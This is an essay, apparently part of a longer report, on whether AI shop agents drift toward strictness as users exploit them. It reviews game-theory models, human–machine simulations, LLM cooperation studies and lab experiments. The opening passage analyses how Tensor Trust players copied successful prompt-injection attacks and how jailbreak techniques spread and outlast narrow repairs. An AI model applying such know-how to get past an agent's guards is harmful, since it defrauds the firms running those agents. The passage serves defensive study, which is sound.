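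The best public data on how people copy such techniques come from Tensor Trust, a game whose players used a language model to guard an account and tried to talk their way past other players' models. Each player could read every attack on their own account. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 563,349 attacks from the game. When an attack beat a player, that player used it against somebody else within a week 10.0% of the time. The figure was 0.7% for attacks that failed and 0.03% for comparable attacks that were circulating but had not reached the player. Most copying of successful attacks happened within a day.

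This supports the model's assumption that people copy what succeeds. But players targeted by a successful attack were no more likely to start attacking than players targeted by a failed one. Players who were already attacking others did nearly all the copying. Exploitation may therefore grow partly because existing exploiters become more effective, while the number of exploiters hardly changes. If so, the model overestimates how quickly honest users turn into exploiters.

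*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tracks techniques for getting round a model's safety training on a website where users voted for them in 2023. Individual techniques went viral and were then replaced by others. Both studies use data from 2023 and early 2024 on people who set out to attack models. They don't show how often an ordinary customer who hears about a trick will try it on a shop's agent, and current models may behave differently.

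### Narrow repairs and general restrictions

When a technique spreads, a firm can block that technique or make its agent less generous to everyone. Suppose 500 of a shop's 10,000 users exploit one weakness and take $20 each. As calculated earlier, the general fraud check would cost the shop $19,500 overall. Now suppose a narrow repair blocks only this technique and wrongly stops one honest customer in a thousand. Even if half of the exploiters soon find a working variant, the shop gains about $4,400, minus the cost of the repair.

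Narrow repairs work less well against variants of an attack. Chen and colleagues measured how much less often attacks succeeded after players changed their defences, compared with the same attacks on other players. Success fell by 47 percentage points for the exact text that had beaten the players, by 25 points for a group that also included close variants, and by 17 points for a still looser group. A repair that covers the underlying weakness is therefore more useful than one that recognises particular wording. If new techniques appear faster than anyone can repair the weaknesses they exploit, a general restriction may be the only defence that works.

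Repairing a weakness quickly matters because losses accelerate as users copy the technique. Suppose ten users try it on the first day and the number doubles daily. They will have taken a total of $1,400 by the end of the third day and $25,400 by the end of the seventh. On the ninth day, more than a quarter of the shop's 10,000 users are exploiting the weakness, well above the 14% at which the general check starts to save more than it costs. A firm that repairs the weakness within a week stays below that threshold.

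After most successful attacks in Tensor Trust, the player who had been attacked did not return within a week. Of those who did, 32% had a new defence in place within an hour of the attack, and 15% had used the attack on someone else in that time.

A developer can repair every copy of an agent at once, but a shop that rents the agent can't update the underlying model. Until the developer repairs it, the shop can only add its own restrictions, such as suspending automatic refunds, and these are likely to be broad. A slow developer can therefore make many shops' agents less generous, even though a narrow repair would fix the weakness.

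### When restrictions outlast exploitation

In this model, generosity has an advantage while exploiters are rare but loses it once they pass the threshold. Guarding also loses its advantage when exploitation falls. This is a problem for the drift argument, because firms have a reason to become stricter during a wave of exploitation and to relax when it ends. The wave may also end without any guarding if people lose interest, as when staff at one company lost interest in pressing an AI shop agent.

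Guarding relaxes in some natural populations. Cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of reed warblers, which defend themselves by throwing out unfamiliar-looking eggs. *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* reports that cuckoos became much rarer at Wicken Fen in England after the 1980s, and that by 2012 the warblers' rejection rate for such eggs had fallen from 74% to 19%. Relaxing makes sense because birds that reject foreign eggs sometimes throw out their own by mistake, as *Divergent Egg‐Rejection Strategies Between Laying and Incubation Periods in the Green‐Backed Tit* notes.

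A warbler that throws out its own egg has fewer chicks, but a firm may never learn which honest customers its agent refused, so it may keep a restriction after exploitation has fallen. Another reason to keep a restriction can be the cost of starting again. *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2017) models a regulator that has to pay extra whenever it resumes inspections, for instance to hire specialists. After it catches an offender, it keeps inspecting for a time even though few firms offend, because stopping would mean paying that cost again later. In the model, the regulator eventually stops and offending returns. A firm that has built a fraud team may likewise keep it longer than current fraud justifies.

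Imitation can completely prevent a return to leniency. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations of finite populations, chance sometimes led every inspector to inspect. Offending then died out, but the inspectors kept inspecting forever because none of them had stopped and could be copied by the others. Similarly, if every shop in an industry restricts its agent, none of them can see how a lenient agent would do. Real firms can escape by experimenting, which the model doesn't allow.

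If an agent stops guarding in a random 1% of encounters, users will hardly notice, so those whom the guard deters will stay honest. The experiment will show the firm how many people exploit the agent now, but not how many would if it removed the guard. The firm would do better to reduce guarding in steps and stop when exploitation starts to rise. In the example with F = $40, a firm that checks every claim could reduce its checks to about 40% of claims, which would cut the cost of wrongful refusals from $3 to $1.20 per user.

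Without such tests, the drift argument can hold even if exploitation never increases in the long run. Each new technique leads to a restriction, and nobody removes it when exploiters move on to another technique, so the agent becomes less generous with every wave.

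## Simulations of populations that mix people and machines

Imitation can spread cooperation as well as exploitation, and several research groups have asked whether machines could set an example of cooperation. In their simulations, human-like players imitate those who do well, while the machines keep the strategy their designer gave them. A machine can therefore lose every encounter and still remain in the population, unlike a strategy in an ordinary evolutionary model.

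### Samaritan and Discriminatory AI

*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) adds machines to a simulated population of 100 people who all play the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each other. Samaritan AI helps everyone, including defectors. Discriminatory AI helps cooperators and refuses defectors, and the main model assumes that it always identifies them correctly.

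From time to time, a person compares their earnings with those of another player, who may be a machine. The person copies the other player's behaviour with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is how much more the other player earns per encounter and β is the strength of selection. If the other player earns 1 less, the person still copies them 48% of the time when β is 0.1, 27% when β is 1, and less than 1% when β is 5. Booker and colleagues call a population with a low β slow-moving and describe it as cautious about change. This is a slightly odd description, because people in such a population change their behaviour often but pay little attention to whether the change pays.

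Samaritans raised human cooperation more when selection was weak, and discriminators raised it more when selection was strong. Booker and colleagues derive a formula for the long-run result when people rarely try new behaviour on their own. With b = 3 and c = 1, it gives the number of machines needed for 100 people to cooperate more than half of the time:

| Strength of selection β | Samaritans needed | Discriminators needed |
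|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 52 |
| 1 | 59 | 52 |
| 5 | about 5,550 | 52 |

A Samaritan gives cooperators and defectors the same help, so people still earn about 1 more per encounter by defecting. It raises cooperation only by example, because some defectors compare themselves with it and copy it. A few examples are enough when people hardly notice payoffs, but almost nobody copies a Samaritan when people copy only those who earn more.

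Discriminators instead encourage cooperation through payoffs. People don't learn to cooperate by copying them, since discriminators treat each person as that person treats them, but cooperators gain b − c from meeting one and defectors gain nothing. Cooperators therefore do better than defectors once discriminators account for more than about c/b of a person's encounters, here one third. The models of reputation have the same threshold. It rises to 56% if the machines misjudge one person in five, and if they misjudge one in three, no number of machines is enough.

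In this model, multiplying all the payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. Samaritans are therefore more likely to influence small courtesies, such as letting a car merge, than decisions about a $500 refund.

The results were similar when players interacted only with their neighbours on a grid or on a network with a few highly connected hubs. Booker and colleagues placed the machines at random, so they did not test whether Samaritans do more good at the hubs. The journal version, *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Moreno Lopez, 2024), adds that if people can tell machines from humans, they cooperate more when they ignore the machines' earnings. By the preprint's equations, if β is 5 and Samaritans make up 30% of a very large population, about 22% of people cooperate when they ignore machines' earnings, compared with about 0.3% when they weigh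 a machine's earnings as they would a person's.

### Machines that act on reputations

In that model, only machines discriminate, but *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2024) lets people do so too. Its population has 100 members, some of them machines, and everyone knows whether each member's reputation is good or bad. People can help everyone, help nobody or help only those with a good reputation, and they tend to copy whoever earns more.

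With b = 2 and c = 1, nearly everybody defected without machines. Adding four machines that helped only good players was enough to make cooperation common under image scoring, simple standing and stern judging, three of the four norms tested. With b = 1.1, simple standing and stern judging needed about 15 machines. Booker and colleagues' formula would require 102 discriminators alongside 100 people even with b = 2. The simulations needed far fewer because the machines only had to get discrimination started. Once enough people also refuse to help defectors, people do most of the punishing.

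People exploited machines that always helped, and cooperation among people hardly changed. Machines that never helped destroyed all cooperation, even when b was high. Discriminating machines had a weaker effect when people could not copy them, but the pattern was the same.

The machines' effect also depended on their own reputations. Under shunning, a norm that approves only of helping good players, discriminating machines had a large effect only if everyone always thought well of them. If everyone always thought badly of them, a few machines still raised cooperation under the other norms, but larger numbers reduced it, partly because the machines did not help one another.

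Cooperation is relatively easy in this model because opinions are shared. When opinions are private, people who refuse to help a defector can damage their own reputations, which is the "punishment dilemma" in the title of the 2025 study by Pires and Santos. In that study, a single machine accounts for a fixed share τ (tau) of each person's encounters. People don't copy the machine, and in the main version they judge it only by whether it helps.

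Without the machine, cooperation was close to zero under every norm except image scoring, where it was modest. With a machine that helped only people it considered good, a small τ raised cooperation considerably under image scoring and simple standing. Under shunning and stern judging, cooperation stayed low until τ reached a threshold and then became almost universal. The payoffs suggest a rough minimum for that threshold. If people's own opinions don't separate helpers from defectors, helping everyone raises a person's payoff only when τb is greater than c, so with b = 3 the machine has to account for more than a third of encounters.

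The machine judges people from its own dealings with them, which far outnumber any one person's, so it distinguishes cooperators from defectors more reliably. The gap between people's opinions of the two groups then widened too. People disagreed with each other less under simple standing and stern judging but more under shunning, so more cooperation did not always mean more agreement.

Once the machine was common enough, most people helped everyone and left it to the machine to refuse defectors. Cooperation then depended on the machine staying in place. A machine that always helped, called a Samaritan, reduced cooperation under image scoring and simple standing. This is consistent with Booker and colleagues' result, because a Samaritan can promote cooperation only if people copy it, and nobody in this model copies machines.

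### Machines on one side of a bargain

Most of these models ignore differences in role, such as the one between a shop's agent and its customers. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) separates the roles in an ultimatum game. A proposer offers a receiver either half or a tenth of a sum of money, and if the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. There are 100 people in each role, and they copy only players in the same role.

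Under the strongest selection, machines that always offered half had no effect. About 58 machines that refused anything less than half made both groups of people fair. About eight machines that predicted the lowest offer each receiver would accept, and made that offer, had the same effect.

The exact numbers should probably not be taken literally. If every human receiver accepts low offers and 58 machines refuse them, a low offer still earns the proposer 0.57 on average, while a fair one earns 0.50. People who follow payoffs would have no reason to switch to fair offers until there were 80 such machines. The predicting machines also produced near-complete fairness in only about half of the parameter combinations Song and colleagues tried, compared with 88% for mixtures of the two simpler kinds.

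Refusing unfair offers still plausibly works better than making generous ones, because a refusal means the proposer gains nothing from a low offer, while a generous offer gives the receiver no reason to demand fairness from others. The predicting machine is a less attractive model for a shop, because an agent following its rule would pay refunds only to customers prepared to fight for them.

### Language models that play over generations

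Other simulations contain no human-like players and let language models write the strategies. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran the ten-generation donation game mentioned earlier with 12 agents built on the same model. In each generation, the agents played 12 rounds and never met the same partner twice. Donors chose how much of their resources to give, and recipients received twice that amount. Donors could see what the recipient had last given, what that recipient's partner had given before, and so on for up to three steps. After each generation, six new agents joined the six survivors and read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

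Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative in three of five runs. Those built on GPT-4o became slightly less cooperative in all five, and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement. Claude's three successful runs began with average donations of 50% to 54%, and the two failures with 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation can't get started if initial donations are below some threshold, although five runs are too few to establish this.

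Some evolved strategies were generous. One from the tenth generation of Claude agents gave at least 25% even to a recipient who had just given nothing. A GPT-4o strategy from the same generation opened with 6% and never gave more than 42%. When donors could also pay to punish recipients, Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters and ended up somewhat richer than without the option.

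Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, tested four newer models, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. Agents with these three attitudes then competed in populations of 12 until one attitude had taken over. With the standard prompt, aggressive agents took over in the following share of 500 runs:

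| Model | Equal start | Equal start, 10% noise | Two-thirds aggressive at start | Two-thirds aggressive, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| *Chance alone* | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Aggressive agents did worse than chance in every case, but noise removed much of the cooperative agents' advantage. When the prompt had Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticise and rewrite its own strategies, aggressive agents that started as the majority in games without noise took over in 59% of runs, up from 12%.

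The differences between developers don't seem to last. GPT-4o was the least cooperative model in Vallinder and Hughes's games, while GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative here. Zúñiga Bolívar also notes an apparent conflict with a simulation by Willis and colleagues, in which hundreds of agents did worse when they used newer models. No published generational study appears to cover the newest models available in late 2026, so these results are weak evidence about the agents firms are deploying now.

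### Would people copy the machine, and would its owner keep it?

In Booker and colleagues' model, a few Samaritans can make most people cooperate if the Samaritans stay in place and people copy them without much regard for payoffs. The Samaritans' survival is an assumption of the model, so this result is not direct evidence against the drift argument.

The assumption about copying is also uncertain. There is no obvious way to tell whether a shop's customers have a β of 0.1 or 5, and the better type of machine depends on which it is. Customers rarely see what a shop's agent earns, and may not see it as something to imitate. In the 1,152-person experiment in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, agents with a fair persona drew as much cooperation as human partners did, but agents with a cooperative persona did not.

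Even if people did copy Samaritans, their owners might not keep them. Suppose that ten firms each run one Samaritan among 100 people, with b = 3, c = 1 and β = 0.1. Nearly everyone cooperates, so each firm earns about 2 per encounter with a person. Now let some firms switch to agents that always defect. Extending Booker and colleagues' formula to this case gives:

| Firms that have switched | People cooperate | A Samaritan earns | A defecting agent earns |
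|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nearly 100% | 2.0 | – |
| 2 | nearly 100% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 84% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1% | −1.0 | 0.04 |

The first three firms gain by switching away from Samaritans because the Samaritans that remain keep people cooperative. A fourth firm would lose by switching, but it would hold back only if it foresaw the collapse. After the collapse, the remaining Samaritans lose money in almost every encounter, and nothing in the model explains why a firm would keep paying for one. In the market that Pilgrim and colleagues built, about two of the 20 agents went bankrupt each round when they had to pay for tokens. A public body might subsidise Samaritans to get people to cooperate more with each other, but a shop would gain little from better cooperation among its customers.

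Discriminators depend less on a patient owner. They lose nothing to the defectors they recognise, so a firm can keep using them even while most people defect. In these simulations, a firm that begins with a Samaritan therefore has a reason to become more selective, as the drift argument predicts. The simulations give it no reason to also refuse people who cooperate, because discriminators influence behaviour by helping those people.

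## Experiments between people and with undisclosed programs

The models rest on assumptions about people that may be wrong. Deterrence works only if people cooperate more when they expect to meet the same partner again. Forgiving mistakes helps most if honest people would otherwise retaliate, and a partner strategy protects an agent only if users discover that cooperating is their best reply.

Laboratory experiments can test these assumptions because the experimenter sets the payoffs and can have a computer play a chosen strategy. They show how people, usually playing for real money, respond to that strategy, but not which strategies would survive selection over generations, since sessions are short and the programs never change. Most of the experiments below paired people with each other or hid that the partner was a program, so they don't show how people treat a partner they know is a machine.

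### How the chance of meeting again affects cooperation

To imitate relationships of uncertain length, experimenters let each game continue after every round with a known probability δ. Participants then start again with a new partner. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 papers, most of which used this method, with 2,415 participants and about 157,000 choices. They estimated how many people would cooperate in the first round of a game whose payoffs are equivalent to the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1:

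| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First game** | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| **Seventh game** | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| **Fifteenth game** | 20% | 50% | 81% |

In their first game, participants hardly take the future into account. By the fifteenth, they cooperate four times as often when the relationship is likely to last as when it will probably end after one round. A firm whose customers are new to its agent should therefore not expect deterrence to work immediately. Customers also have to guess how likely they are to deal with the agent again, whereas the participants knew the odds of another round.

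The theoretical threshold for this game is δ = 1/3, but at δ = 0.5 only about half of experienced players cooperate. Across all the payoffs in the survey, 49% cooperated at the start of the seventh game when cooperation could be an equilibrium, and 14% when it couldn't. Uncertainty about the partner probably explains much of the remaining defection. If every partner is either a grim trigger player or an unconditional defector, and b = 3 and c = 1, grim trigger earns more than defecting when the share of grim trigger players exceeds (1 − δ)/(2δ). The required share is 50% at δ = 0.5 but only 6% at δ = 0.9. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation only where the required share was low. A firm could reduce this uncertainty by publishing its agent's policy, if users believe it.

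People also carry expectations from one partner to the next. If the last partner began by cooperating, a participant was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the new one. An agent that treats honest users harshly may therefore make them less cooperative with other agents too.

### A slightly generous partner

Van Lange and colleagues tested whether a little generosity repairs the damage from errors. In each round, participants had ten coins and chose how many to give to a partner. A coin was worth half a guilder to its owner and a whole guilder to the other player. The partner was a program that varied its response times to seem human. Both versions of the program gave six coins in the first round. After that, one gave as many coins as it had just received, like tit for tat, and the other gave one more, up to the limit of ten.

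The game lasted 53 rounds. In three of the four conditions, the computer removed two coins from a gift in every sixth round, and the recipient could not tell an error from a deliberately small gift. The 184 participants in the analysis chose to give the following number of coins on average:

| Whose gifts the errors affected | To the exact partner | To the generous partner |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 7.6 | 6.8 |
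| Both players' | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| The participant's | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| The partner's | 4.6 | 6.3 |

Errors sharply reduced gifts to the exact partner but had no significant effect on gifts to the generous one. Without errors, gifts to the two partners did not differ significantly. Errors mainly limited how much cooperation grew. Without them, average gifts rose from 4.5 coins in the first six rounds to 8.3 in the last five. With errors, they rose by only between 1.4 and 2.8 coins. Participants also formed a worse opinion of the exact partner when there were errors, although it followed the same rule.

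A principal would care more about what the partner earned. Averaged over all conditions, the generous program earned 7.97 guilders a round and the exact one 7.86, so generosity slightly raised the program's earnings, but the participants received most of the extra gain. Judging by the average gifts, the generous program earned about 0.3 guilders a round more than the exact one when there were errors, and about 0.6 less when there were none. This fits the models, in which noise makes forgiveness worthwhile. However, the stakes were weak, because the guilders were hypothetical and participants believed only that higher earnings would improve their chances in a raffle for a book voucher.

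In *The robustness of the "Raise-The-Stakes" strategy*, Van den Bergh and Dewitte had 57 students play a similar ten-round game, with pay that depended on their results. In some games they warned the students that a network problem might alter their choices, although none were altered. The warning made the students less willing to increase their gifts. Knowing that errors are possible can therefore make people cautious instead of forgiving, and telling users that an AI agent makes mistakes could have the same effect.

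Van den Bergh and Dewitte also tested a partner that always gave one coin less than it had just received. The students gradually gave it less, and it ended with 131 coins on average, compared with 165 for a partner that matched their gifts. An agent that tries to gain a little on every exchange may lose far more because others cooperate less with it.

### How people forgive

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play the donation game with each other for money. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8, and in the main sessions one move in eight came out reversed. Players learned of their own errors but not their partner's. Cooperating cost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session.

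With this much noise, the deterrence condition requires b to be at least 1.52 times c even against strict tit for tat, so the lowest benefit just misses it. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which strategies best explained people's choices in their last four games. A lenient strategy here is one that doesn't punish a first defection:

| Benefit relative to cost | Rounds with cooperation | Players with a lenient strategy | Unconditional defectors | Most profitable strategy in use |
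|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 18% | 29% | Unconditional defection |
| 2 | 49% | 62% | 17% | Stop cooperating for good after two bad rounds in a row |
| 2.5 | 61% | 60% | 14% | Defect twice after two defections in a row |
| 4 | 59% | 63% | 23% | Tit for two tats |

At the three higher benefits, people kept cooperating 63% to 67% of the time after a partner's first defection. In comparison sessions without errors, where the benefit was four times the cost, they did so 42% of the time. Many said they had given the partner the benefit of the doubt. They were less forgiving once cooperation had broken down, and returned to it in 18% to 33% of the rounds where they could have.

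By the deterrence condition, a player who remembers only the last move could safely forgive up to 24%, 39% and 62% of defections at these three benefits. People forgave first defections more often than that, but most of the lenient strategies punish a second or third defection in a row. A player could still have exploited them at the highest benefit by defecting once at the start and then playing tit for two tats, which would have earned 0.2% more than any strategy in use. There was no sign that anyone did this.

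Leniency helped mainly in comparison with never forgiving. In simulations based on the estimated mix of strategies, at the highest benefit, tit for two tats scored 29.7 points a game, strict tit for tat 29.0, grim trigger 24.0 and unconditional defection 21.0. At the lowest benefit, the order reversed, with unconditional defection scoring 3.7 points and tit for two tats 1.5. Leniency is therefore a good policy only where cooperation benefits both sides enough.

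Unconditional defectors persisted even where they earned the least. At the three higher benefits, between 9% and 16% of participants defected in more than 85% of their rounds, so they rarely saw what cooperation could bring. Some users will probably exploit an AI agent in the same way, even if cooperating would serve them better. A principal that meets the deterrence condition must still be able to absorb the losses these users cause.

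The main result seems reliable. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, lists one replication attempt, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and records it as successful. Dal Bó and Fréchette compared strategies across several studies. Lenient or forgiving strategies that need more than a one-step rule made up an average of 15% of the total when players saw each other's moves accurately, and 51% when they didn't.

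People can usually talk to the agents they deal with, but most of these experiments did not allow communication. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages. In pairs of people, players cooperated in 87% of decisions that followed a proposal to cooperate and in about 80% of other decisions. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that talk can replace forgiveness.

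### People against extortionate and generous programs

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested zero-determinant strategies on 60 biology students in Germany. These strategies fix the relation between the two players' payoffs. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four programs, two extortionate and two generous. The instructions did not say how long the game would last or whether the opponent was a person. The game used Axelrod's payoffs, and each point was worth ten cents.

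If a student always cooperated, the stronger extortioner would earn about 37 cents a round and the student 19, while a generous program and the student would earn 30 each. The incentive to cooperate was similar with both kinds of program. By always cooperating instead of always defecting, a student would gain about 9 cents a round against the stronger extortioner and 8 against the more generous of the two generous programs.

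Students nevertheless cooperated in only 34% of rounds with extortioners, compared with 68% with generous programs. The extortioners outscored every student they met but earned 19 and 21 cents a round, while the generous programs earned about 24. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students who faced an extortioner never cooperated, as did only one of the 30 who faced a generous program.

For every ten percentage points by which students reduced their cooperation with the stronger extortioner, they lost about 1 cent a round and the extortioner lost about 3. Hilbe and colleagues regard this reduced cooperation as costly punishment of unfairness, and more than half of the students said that equality had influenced their choices. Simple reciprocity could also explain much of the reduction. The students cooperated 81% of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 22% of the time after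 it had defected. Since extortioners never cooperate after mutual defection, a student who copied the opponent's moves would eventually get stuck in mutual defection. Under either explanation, a principal whose agent extorts loses cooperation that a generous agent would have kept.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found an exception. They tested the stronger extortionate program and the more generous of the two generous programs on 256 students in China. They varied the length of the game, and told half of the students that they would play a fixed computer program and the others only that they would play a fixed opponent.

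| Rounds | Students knew it was a program | Which program earned more |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | Generous |
| 60 | Yes | No significant difference |
| 500 | No | Generous, by a wider margin |
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate |

The first row reproduces the German result, so a difference between the two groups of students is unlikely to explain the exception. Extra time alone doesn't explain it either, because students who did not know they faced a program cooperated less and less with the extortioner over 500 rounds. Students who did know cooperated with it more over time, from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Against these students, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points a round over the whole game and the generous program 2.26. The students cooperated about equally often with both programs, but the relation each program enforces implies that they earned about 1.65 points a round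 from the extortioner and 2.75 from the generous program.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine and need many rounds to work out a strategy that involves chance. Students who didn't know they faced a program could also hope to win better terms by refusing.

Other experiments found that extortion can last among people when it brings additional rewards or when one side has more power. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) found that a bonus for whoever finished with the higher score kept extortion going. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski gave some players more power than others. Those who used it to extort their partners earned substantially more than players in the same position who didn't.

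These results suggest that if users think they may be dealing with a person, a firm that compares an extortionate agent with a generous one will probably find the generous one more profitable. If users know the agent is a fixed program and use it hundreds of times, the firm may earn more by giving them less, even if none of them tries to exploit the agent. That pressure toward stricter agents would come from users' willingness to accept poor terms, which is not one of the drift argument's premises.

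But the students could not leave, and Wang and colleagues note that people can escape this kind of extortion only if they have an alternative. Most shoppers could switch sellers long before their five-hundredth purchase. People who depend on a public office or a dominant platform often can't leave, so an extortionate agent is more likely to be profitable in those settings.

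## Experiments in which people know their partner is a machine

Most users of an AI agent know or can guess that it isn't a person. In many experiments, people cooperate less with a partner they know or believe is a machine, an effect researchers call the machine penalty. A firm that judges its risks from experiments between people might therefore underestimate how much users will exploit its agent.

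### Nine one-shot experiments

Karpus and colleagues recruited 1,975 people in the United States through an online labour market for nine experiments. Each person played one game once, knowing whether the partner was a human or an AI agent. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same game. In the first eight experiments, participants also predicted their partner's choice, which let the researchers distinguish people who cooperated less with a machine because they expected it to defect from those who expected it to cooperate and saw a chance to take advantage.

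In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points for each side or trust the second player. The second player can then give both sides 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The other games have simultaneous moves:

| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
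| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People's expectations of humans and AI agents did not differ significantly in any game. First players in the trust game, who had no opportunity to exploit anyone, trusted both about equally. Second players, who could exploit their partner, repaid an AI less than half as often as they repaid a human.

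A first player who trusts earns 70 points if the second player repays and nothing otherwise, so trusting earns more on average than the safe 30 points only if more than 43% of second players repay. At the rates in the table, a human who trusts earns 52.5 points on average and an AI that trusts earns 23.8. A principal would therefore have done better with an agent that trusted nobody, as the drift argument predicts. However, the AI in this experiment could not remember other players or meet them again.

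In chicken, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. A player who expects the partner to defect should cooperate, so people might cooperate less with an AI because they trust it more. Karpus and colleagues therefore looked only at participants who expected their partner to cooperate. In chicken, 73% of them cooperated with a human and 57% with an AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, the figures were 71% and 54%.

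People might also have defected because they wanted to beat a machine, and the stag hunt tests this. If both players cooperate, each earns 100 points. A player who defects against a cooperating partner earns only 50 but leaves the partner with nothing, so someone who cared more about winning than about points would defect. People did not cooperate significantly less with the AI than with humans, so the desire for points explains defection in the other games better than rivalry does. Rivalry may still play a small part, because among those who expected their partner to cooperate, 98% cooperated with a human and 91% with an AI. Karpus and colleagues attribute that gap to participants being less sure of their predictions about the AI.

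Four of the experiments repeated the trust game and chicken with different descriptions of the AI. People still exploited it in the trust game, but the effect in chicken was weaker. The ninth experiment tested whether people would exploit a partner who had clearly been kind to them. After the partner had taken a risk for no possible gain, the participant chose between $1 each and $2 for themselves. Of those with a human partner, 43% shared the money, compared with 22% of those with an AI.

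### Guilt, country and the person behind the machine

In the ninth experiment, participants who kept all the money felt significantly less guilty if their partner was an AI. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* describes consistent evidence from brain-imaging studies, in which a brain region associated with negative emotions responded more strongly to unfair offers from humans than to unfair offers from machines.

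Guilt may also explain a difference between countries. In a later study, Karpus and colleagues had 600 people in Japan play the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, with translated instructions and similar pay. The participants cooperated equally with AI agents and humans, and felt much the same about exploiting either. The researchers had predicted that they would exploit AI agents too, though perhaps less than Americans did. The study doesn't prove that guilt caused the difference, because participants reported their feelings after they had chosen. It also reused the American data from 2021, so it is not a second test of the American result. A Chinese experiment described below found a machine penalty, so the Japanese result may not extend to the rest of East Asia.

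People may feel less guilty about exploiting a machine because they think nobody loses. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed the instructions of more than 160 experiments and found that researchers handled the machine's earnings very differently. In their own experiment with 1,198 people, participants cared substantially more about a machine partner's payoff, and reciprocated more, when they knew that a human would receive the money than when they knew that nobody would. Participants who knew nothing about the machine's earnings showed only weak concern.

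A shop might therefore reduce exploitation by telling customers whose money pays for false claims. This would probably work better for a family business than for a large company. In two of the 2021 experiments, participants exploited the AI in the trust game even though they knew it earned money for an institution. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when an AI made decisions for somebody else. They behaved normally when they weren't sure whether an AI was involved.

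Karpus and colleagues note that firms might be tempted by that last result to hide that their agents are machines, but warn that this could backfire. If people can't tell whether they are dealing with a machine, they may start to treat other humans worse too.

### Repetition without talk

Repeated play gives people a selfish reason to cooperate, but they may still cooperate less with machines than with humans. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) compared one-shot games with games that had a fixed number of rounds. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, people were as likely to cooperate with an artificial agent as with a human. In the repeated game, they were less likely to cooperate with the agent and more likely to defect while expecting it to cooperate, even though it acted on behalf of a human.

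The one-shot result conflicts with that of Karpus and colleagues, possibly because a human was behind the agent. If so, this did not protect the agent once play was repeated. Perhaps people needed a few rounds to become confident that the agent would let them get away with defecting.

Games with a fixed number of rounds are also a poor test of deterrence. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so purely selfish players defect there. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Customers rarely know which purchase will be their last, so games with an uncertain end are closer to a shop's situation.

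Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) studied games without a fixed end, in which people faced learning algorithms that either imitated humans or maximised profit. A theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's behaviour better when the algorithm maximised profit. People therefore seem to respond to incentives when they play against machines, perhaps more so when the machine clearly maximises profit.

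### Talk before play

Few of these experiments let people talk to the machine. In *Playing Against the Machine*, the economists Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people in Britain play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner. After every round, the game continued with probability 0.8. Most participants knowingly played against GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI. Some could chat with it before the first round of each game, some before every round, and some not at all. A fourth group chatted with another person before every round.

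| Partner and chat | Rounds in which participants cooperated | Games in which cooperation broke down |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% | 64% |
| AI, chat before the first round | 84% | 27% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% | 32% |
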